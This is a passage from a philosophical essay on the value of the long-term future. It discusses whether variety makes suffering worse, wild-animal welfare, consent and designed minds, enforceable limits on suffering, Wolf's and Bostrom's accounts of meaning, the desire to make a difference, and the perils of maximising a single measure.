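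If suffering saturates, variety also makes a collection of torments worse. MacAskill imagines a *Diverse Hell*, where Satan tortures an enormous number of people, each in a different way, and some suffer slightly more than others. *Uniform Hell* has the same number of people, but all are copies of whoever suffers most in Diverse Hell. MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse, although it contains less suffering. He notes that Dante and several religious traditions filled their hells with many different torments. But those torments vary partly so that each punishment fits its sin, and the punishment of Sisyphus, who rolls his boulder uphill for ever, frightens us because it is repetitive.

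Suppose three people in Diverse Hell suffer 8, 9 and 10 units at separate points on the map. With the same φ, their suffering subtracts about 2.7 from the future's value. If all three instead suffered 10 units of the same torture, it would subtract only about 0.97. Satan could therefore make the future much better by giving everyone the worst of the three tortures. This is harder to accept than the corresponding result about happiness, where people who are slightly less happy for the sake of variety still have good lives. Here, two of the three people suffer more so that everyone suffers in the same way.

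In a reply to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill suggests a variant with many types of good experience but only one type of bad. Diverse Hell then subtracts 27/28 and Uniform Hell 30/31, so Uniform Hell is slightly worse, which seems right. But the variant also makes it more common for added suffering to count for little. Toothache, grief and torture all contribute to the same point, so each makes the others count for less, and agony can count for little even without any near-copies of it. MacAskill could raise the limit to compensate, but the further he raises it, the more influence tiny chances of vast suffering will have.

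### Variety and wild animals

One reader of the Forethought replies worries that the Saturation View might give animal suffering too little weight, because human experiences vary more than animal ones and so cover more of the map. Livermore's worry about half-taming wild animals raises the more direct question of whether variety could be a reason not to relieve pain.

Livermore imagines a Managed Nature Program that gives wild animals contraceptives to limit their numbers, feeds predators a vegetarian diet, and provides toys for them to hunt. The alternative is humane farming rules that reduce animal suffering by one unit for every $1,000. If Managed Nature costs $800 per unit, a million dollars spent on it would prevent 1,250 units of suffering, while the same amount spent on the farming rules would prevent 1,000. Livermore thinks we might still have reason to choose the farming rules, because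 domestic animals have much less variety to lose.

His own account of bad experiences weakens this argument. Later in the paper, he considers whether unusual suffering adds valuable variety. If it did, a future in which someone suffers in rare ways could be better than one in which they have a good but common life. He therefore concludes that only variety among good experiences counts, and that suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare. The terror of a gazelle in a lion's jaws then adds nothing to the value of wild nature. Taming might still deprive the lion of some of the excitement of hunting, or the gazelle of some of its pleasure in running, but that is a much smaller loss than losing the whole variety of wild experience.

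Since Weitzman's measure doesn't depend on how many animals of each kind there are, a few unmanaged reserves would preserve almost all the variety, and the programme could help animals everywhere else. Suppose also that, instead of animals, a forest people with a unique culture were losing many of their children to a disease that outsiders can cure. Few of us would withhold the medicine just because healthier families might live less distinctively.

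Livermore mentions other reasons to leave wild animals alone, including the risk of unintended harm and respect for their freedom to live their own lives. These seem stronger than the appeal to variety, though a gazelle can't leave its world or change what the lion eats.

### Suffering that nobody chose

People can have good reasons to want a hard life. Suppose some mountaineers choose to live in a world with dangerous peaks, bitter winters and no painkillers. They know what to expect and can leave whenever they like. An authority that stopped them would replace their judgement with its own.

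Knutsson and Vinding think severe suffering is so important partly because of the victim's attitude. It matters if victims find their situation unbearable, deny that anything could make up for it, or cannot judge or consent at all. A mountaineer who is glad of the cold is in none of these positions. If she breaks her back and begs for morphine, her earlier agreement no longer shows that she accepts the pain. She may have had no idea what such pain would be like when she agreed, though one could argue that she was entitled to bind herself in advance.

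Her children never agreed to be created, but nobody does, so a demand for prior consent would rule out happy children as well as miserable ones. We might ask instead whether a child is likely to be glad of the life it gets. This is a reasonable test for ordinary parents, but it fails when someone can design the child's attitudes, because a designer could create beings who suffer constantly and insist that it is worthwhile. Nozick similarly had to exclude from his model people who want nothing more than to be slaves.

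We have to judge how such beings' lives feel, not just whether they approve of them. The same is true of infants, wild animals and any conscious characters in Yampolskiy's personal universes. Defenders of choice therefore can't leave all judgements about good lives to the inhabitants, as they had hoped, because some inhabitants are unable to judge and others have judgement that somebody else designed.

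### A floor, a way out or a ban

A plural future could limit suffering in several ways without deciding which world is best.

| Limit | Who would enforce it | What it costs in choice |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare floor for every being in every world | Inspectors with access to all worlds, including private simulations | Privacy, and ways of life that involve great hardship |
| Guaranteed exit | A common government with an office in each world | The power to keep members, and some resources for those who leave |
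| A ban on creating some kinds of beings | Whoever oversees reproduction, genetic design and large computers | The freedom of parents, researchers and settlers to create the beings they want |

The Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed a principle in 1979 that could support a floor. According to Knutsson and Vinding, it forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means that someone else dies, suffers unbearably or is degraded. The floor would have to apply to each individual, since a world with high average welfare could still contain torture. Inspectors would need to judge the welfare of minds very unlike their own. They could exempt the mountaineers, but not their children, for as long as the mountaineers still approve of their hardships. Closing a world that is too poor to meet the standard might harm the people the floor is meant to protect, so richer worlds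 would have to send help.

Guaranteed exit interferes least with how people live, and it gives most of them more choice. A competent adult who can leave a harsh world may not need a floor as well. But exit doesn't help those who can't ask to leave, and a digital being designed for one environment may be unable to live in any other. People who escape also leave other victims behind.

A ban can take effect before anyone suffers. This matters most for digital minds, because a computer could run the same torment millions of times before an inspector arrived. The authorities might ban the creation of minds that are designed to suffer, or that can suffer but can't leave or call for help. The second category includes human babies, so the ban would need an exception for beings with a guardian who is able and obliged to relieve their pain. Wild animals on a newly settled planet would usually have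 no such guardian, so the ban would prevent settlers from creating a wilderness there, though it wouldn't require killing any existing animals.

All these limits require somebody to have power over many worlds, and whoever has it could use it to cause terrible suffering. Suppose enforcement reduces the share of terrible worlds from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, but with probability p a tyrant takes over the enforcing authority and makes every world terrible. The expected share of terrible worlds is then p + (1 − p)/100,000, so enforcement reduces expected suffering only if p is below about 0.1 per cent. Inspectors who answer to many independent worlds, and who can search computers but not command armies, might keep the risk lower than a single government could, but they would find it harder to stop a powerful world that refused to let them in.

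The worlds might agree to such limits in advance. Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends promoting both moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and stable political institutions that make compromise easier. The mountaineers could accept inspections of their nurseries and computers, and painkillers for their children, in return for a promise that nobody will interfere with how the adults climb.

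## Meaning and impact

The mountaineers would be warmer, safer and perhaps happier in another world. They might say they stay because climbing gives their lives meaning. A volunteer who gets up at three in the morning to search for a lost climber might say she wants to make a difference. An optimiser could treat meaning and impact as two more goods and aim for a future with as much of each as possible. That makes sense only if meaning and impact come in amounts we can add up, and if more is always better.

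### What makes a life meaningful

Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that a life is meaningful when the person living it loves things worth loving and actively engages with them. Someone who is bored by everything she does lacks meaning, however useful she is. The things a person loves must also have some value that doesn't depend on her attitude to them. And she must act on that love, for example by creating or protecting those things, rather than only admire them from a distance.

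Wolf thinks meaning is distinct from both happiness and morality. Her example is staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume for a parade. She does it out of love, even though she would be better off asleep, duty doesn't require it, and she doesn't think it is the best thing she could do for the world.

On a rival view, meaning is the feeling of fulfilment people get from following their passion. Wolf tests this view with a story by the philosopher Richard Taylor, in which the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling his stone. Taylor thinks Sisyphus now has a good life. Wolf replies that Sisyphus's work is as futile as before. Either the substance makes him see something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so he no longer notices how pointless the work is. He is therefore worse off in one respect, even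 if he is better off overall.

If meaning is a feeling, a hedonist already counts it as welfare, and a planner might use the injection to produce it with the fewest resources. On Wolf's account, a trillion contented stone-rollers would have no meaning in their lives, and making them useful wouldn't change that. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's rolling stone, without his knowing, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. He does real good, but it adds no meaning to his life because he doesn't care about it.

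Wolf admits she has no satisfactory theory of what makes a project worthwhile. She thinks that anyone may judge, that everyone can be wrong, and that almost anything many people have long valued is probably valuable. She also expects new kinds of value to appear, as new art forms have. If she is right, nobody today could give a planner a complete list of worthwhile projects. But she doesn't leave everything to a world's inhabitants. If they all freely devoted themselves to crossword puzzles, she would still think they were missing something.

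### Does meaning add up?

Wolf holds that we have at least as much reason to increase people's opportunities for meaning as to want them to be happy. It seems to follow that a future is better, other things being equal, if more of its inhabitants live meaningful lives. But counting meaningful lives is different from measuring how much meaning each contains, and Wolf does not want to rank lives by how meaningful they are. She doubts that it makes sense to maximise meaning even within one life, and even if that meant sacrificing nothing else. A woman devoted to her children and her cello doesn't obviously need a third passion. Wolf tells people who despair at being tiny specks in a vast universe to think about the quality of their contribution, not its size, and says that those who still want to make a big splash "will just have to get over it".

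People who try too hard to live meaningfully may also fail, because they are thinking about themselves and not about what they love. This is a reason not to pursue one's own meaning too directly, but a planner could still try to maximise everyone else's.

A planner who added meaning to welfare could have reason to leave a disease uncured. Suppose a disease lowers the welfare of each of 100 patients by 1 unit, while caring for them adds 3 units of meaning to the life of each of 50 nurses. By the planner's count, the disease does 150 units of good and 100 of harm, so the planner should not cure it. Giving meaning less weight only increases the number of nurses needed to reach the same result.

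No good nurse would want a planner to keep people sick so that her work stays meaningful. Her work is worth doing because her patients' health matters, and if she cares about them, she would rather they had never fallen ill. The meaning the planner is trying to preserve depends on wanting patients to be well. So although we can count how many people have meaningful work, it would be a mistake to create needs in order to raise the number.

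### When nothing needs doing

A sufficiently advanced civilisation might leave everyone with nothing to do, like nurses after the disease they treat has been cured. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that people in most utopias still have problems but handle them better, for example by sharing scarce goods fairly or giving everyone free health care. Bostrom instead asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where human effort serves no practical purpose and people can change human nature as they like.

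Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem. Hammerton (2024) reports in a review of *Deep Utopia* that Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. But in a solved world, even private efforts become unnecessary. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep, and a machine could edit your brain to give you a new skill without study.

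Bostrom is still optimistic. Life in such a world could contain intense pleasure and beauty, which might make up for a loss of meaning. AI systems could also design challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". And he doubts that a meaningful life has to achieve anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that it does require directing oneself towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh meaning against other goods, so we can't tell whether the pleasures of a solved world would compensate for what people lose.

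Wolf's account lies between Metz's and Bostrom's. She requires more than appreciation, but accepts any way of actively affirming what one loves. Someone who learns a string quartet by heart or keeps her grandmother's festival going would qualify, even if machines could play the quartet better and organise a grander festival.

Some tasks also require a particular person. Wolf visits her brother in hospital when he is irritable and in pain. A machine might be more patient company, but it can't give him a visit from his sister. It also can't apologise on her behalf, or be the old friend who remembers his childhood. People in a solved world would have more to do than play games, unless they changed themselves so much that they no longer cared who kept them company.

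Games might also be a source of meaning. Choosing a goal isn't enough to make it worthwhile, since Sisyphus's task would be pointless even if he had chosen it. But Wolf suggests that an activity is a better source of meaning if it is challenging and develops a person's abilities, and her examples of worthwhile pursuits include running and playing the cello. People already compete at running even though cars are faster. A climber who ignores the lift beside her route still needs strength and judgement, so her climb is worth doing even though the limit is artificial.

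Other artificial limits are harder to defend. Suppose an authority secretly damages a town's water system every spring so that its engineers will feel needed. The engineers love their difficult work but are mistaken about what it achieves, like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Or suppose doctors ban medical machines to keep their patients coming. The doctors gain a purpose, but their patients get worse treatment. Limits like the climber's avoid both faults, because the people who accept them know about them and bear the disadvantages themselves. A whole world could do the same by banning recorded music so that its musicians have an audience, provided that people who prefer recordings can leave.

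### Do duplicates make a project pointless?

Livermore stipulates that the people in his Copied Colonies don't mind having thousands of near-copies with the same projects, but he considers the reply that they *should* mind. If they should, their lives might go worse without their noticing. He avoids this issue by defining welfare only in terms of how people feel or what they actually want. Wolf's account lets us ask whether the colonists would be right to mind.

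Suppose Mara composes a symphony in one of 4,000 identical colonies, and her counterpart in each of the others composes the same one. If the colonies never communicate, her audience has no other way to hear it, so her work is as worthwhile as if no one else had composed it. This is even clearer if she spends her evenings nursing her father, since none of her counterparts can care for him.

Mara's case would be different if her colony could have received a recording of the symphony from another colony. She would still have exercised her talent, but her listeners wouldn't have needed her to. Her position would be similar to that of a man Wolf describes, who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. Wolf grants that an extra copy may be worth something, but not enough to deserve a life's work when libraries and bookshops already have plenty.

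Duplicates therefore undermine a project when they give people what the project was meant to provide. Colonies that never meet don't do this for each other. If Mara still feels deflated, she may have hoped to add something new to the universe, which is the kind of ambition Wolf advises people to give up. Someone who objects to identical colonies would do better to argue that variety is good in itself than that the colonists' lives lack meaning.

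MacAskill's claim that first achievements have special value gives a reason to want variety, though it might seem to rescue the objection. Roald Amundsen's party reached the South Pole in December 1911, about five weeks before Robert Scott's. Scott's journey was extraordinarily hard, but Amundsen had achieved something that Scott no longer could. Part of the difference was practical, because the first party showed that people could get there. The rest resembles winning a race, which only one competitor can do. A civilisation can't create more first arrivals at the same pole, so it can have more firsts only by finding more kinds of things to do.

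But it is a weak reason when the colonies are very far apart. Suppose two of them prove the same theorem, and neither could have sent the other a signal in time. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which proof came first, and none of them is mistaken. We could call each proof a first within its own region, but then identical colonies can all have firsts, and this argument no longer favours different ones.

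### Wanting to be the one

"Impact" can mean the good that results from what a person does, and people who want that good to happen may also want to be the ones who bring it about. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) separates these two wishes. It defines pure benevolence as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. For example, Jacinta and Abdullah see a child drowning in a pond where there is space for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. Her choice isn't purely benevolent, since the child would be safer with Abdullah.

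We could instead measure Jacinta's impact by how much better things turn out than if she had done nothing. She would then have no reason to get in Abdullah's way. But even this measure can lead people to hope for worse disasters. Jon hears of a landslide and can help with the rescue. If the disaster is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes for the severe one because he would save more people. A future in which everybody had as much impact as possible would need disasters to keep happening.

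Jon can't act on his preference, because he has no control over the landslide. But when outcomes are uncertain, the wish to make a difference can affect what people do. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Rio and Renzo, who must each choose between two ways of saving lives. *Safe* saves two lives for certain but also does some harm. If the harm is as bad as losing half a life, the net benefit is 1.5 lives. *Risky* saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both of them choose *Risky*, one is certain to save four lives and the other none.

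| Choices | Rio's difference | Renzo's difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rio chooses Safe, Renzo Risky | 1.5 | 0 or 4 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Both choose Risky | 0 or 4 | 4 or 0 | 4 |

Suppose each of them dislikes the risk of making no difference, and scores an option by the average square root of the difference they personally make. Safe scores √1.5, or about 1.22. Risky scores half of √4, which is 1. Each therefore chooses Safe, whatever the other does, and together they achieve 3. If both had chosen Risky, they would have achieved 4 for certain.

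Purely benevolent people can also fail as a group. Two friends who want to have lunch together may end up in different restaurants, but a phone call would solve this. But Rio and Renzo could talk, agree on every fact, and still each prefer Safe. They would choose well if they cared about the difference they make together. However, it is hard to see why the group should include only the two of them, and once it includes everyone, they just care how good the outcome is. The forum post *Doing good best isn't the EA ideal* argues more generally that what maximises an individual's impact is rarely best for a group.

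The same aversion to risk can mislead someone acting alone. Suppose that if she does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A would change these values to 20 and 10, and option B would change them to 10 and 25. B is better because it gives equal chances of 10 and 25, while A gives equal chances of 10 and 20. But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, whereas B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 25 on tails. Under the square-root rule, A scores about 3.2 and B scores 2.5, so she chooses the worse option.

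This could matter in a future with many worlds. Suppose each of 1,000 founders can copy a proven way of life, which adds 1.5 units of value, or try a new one, which independently has an even chance of adding 4 or nothing. If all of them copy, they add 1,500 units. If all of them experiment, they add 2,000 on average and almost certainly more than 1,800. Founders who want to be sure that they personally have done some good will copy, and the future will be less valuable and less varied. But about 500 of the experiments would fail, and a founder who copies the proven way to spare the people who would live in a failed world isn't making Rio's mistake.

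Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who want to make a difference really want their lives to be meaningful. They reply that if benevolence is supposed to provide the meaning, it is hardly coherent to seek meaning in a way that does less good. This is convincing about Jacinta, but the butterfly costume Wolf made for her daughter is different. Her daughter may treasure it even if a shop sells a better one, because who made it is part of its value. By contrast, it doesn't matter who rescues a drowning child.

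### When the measure is wrong

Even people who don't want credit have to decide what counts as good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned in "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" (2022) that maximising one measure is dangerous when the measure may be wrong. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

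Toby Ord takes up the phrase in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours and explains why the danger is greatest near the maximum. If we list the ways to improve a measure from most to least effective, the ones at the top often improve other things too. A new runner, for example, gets faster, fitter and happier. The changes near the bottom barely improve the measure and badly damage things it leaves out. To cut the last few seconds from her time, the runner may have to give up her friends and her career. Ord sees the same problem in targets for hospital waiting times, which work well until staff start to sacrifice the quality of care to meet them.

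Suppose a council judges its world by happiness alone and has three policies available. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Change in happiness | Change in freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Cure common diseases | +60 | +20 |
| Shorten the working week | +35 | +10 |
| Put a mood drug in the water supply | +5 | −60 |

The first two policies achieve 95 per cent of the possible gain in happiness and also increase freedom. A council that insists on the remaining 5 per cent will destroy more freedom than those policies created.

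A maximiser can reply that the council should allow for error. Suppose the council thinks there is a probability p that freedom matters as much as happiness, and that otherwise freedom doesn't matter at all. The expected value of adding the drug is then 5 − 60p, which is negative once p is above about 8 per cent. So a council that maximises expected value will leave the drug out if it has even modest doubts. Ord likewise thinks that uncertainty about morality should make people hedge against such extreme choices. He adds that even someone certain that only happiness matters has a reason to stop short of the maximum, because they have to cooperate with people who value other things.

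This reply shows that Karnofsky's warning doesn't refute maximising as such, but the reply works only because the council has thought of freedom. The council can't estimate how a policy affects a good that nobody has yet identified, and its estimate of how likely it is to be wrong may also be wrong. The warning therefore still supports a rule of thumb that a maximiser can adopt too, which is to distrust drastic measures that promise only a small further gain.

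How much value the rule loses depends on how quickly value falls as we move away from the best option. Ord compares saving 1 life, 99 lives and 100 lives, and says the important thing is to avoid saving only one. He recommends striving for excellence instead of perfection. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. If so, stopping short could lose most of the possible value instead of a twentieth of it. But a small error in the measure could then lead a civilisation to produce the wrong thing everywhere and lose just as much, so the council would have a greater need to be right before it commits everything.

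### What to promote and what to leave to people

We should promote the good that people do for one another, but not how much of it any particular person can take credit for. Suppose Jon wants to be a rescuer. If machines can prevent every landslide, he will never save anyone, but that is not a reason to let landslides happen. He is free to want to rescue people as long as nobody else is worse off for it. He can join a mountain rescue team if it needs him, but he should step aside when someone else would do better.

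Meaning is harder to promote because nobody can give it to someone else. Wolf notes that people can't simply choose to find something engaging. But she adds that many people lack the freedom or leisure to look for what they would love, because of their health, poverty or political circumstances. Others can change that by giving them time, security, an education and perhaps a musical instrument. Each person can then decide how to use these opportunities, even though some will choose less meaningful activities, such as crosswords.

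If someone has a project that gives her life meaning, other people have a reason to honour it, which takes more than counting its value in a total. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Wolf quotes, thought it absurd to expect a man to abandon what his life is about when "the sums come in from the utility network". Suppose the authorities calculate that a cellist would do slightly more good as an engineer working on asteroid defence. They may tell her so and offer to train her, but they should not force her to change careers. If an asteroid is approaching and only she can deflect it, most of us would let them insist, as we would let them keep Tomas for one more day. When the danger has passed, they should let her go back to her cello, even if they calculate that she would still do more good as an engineer.
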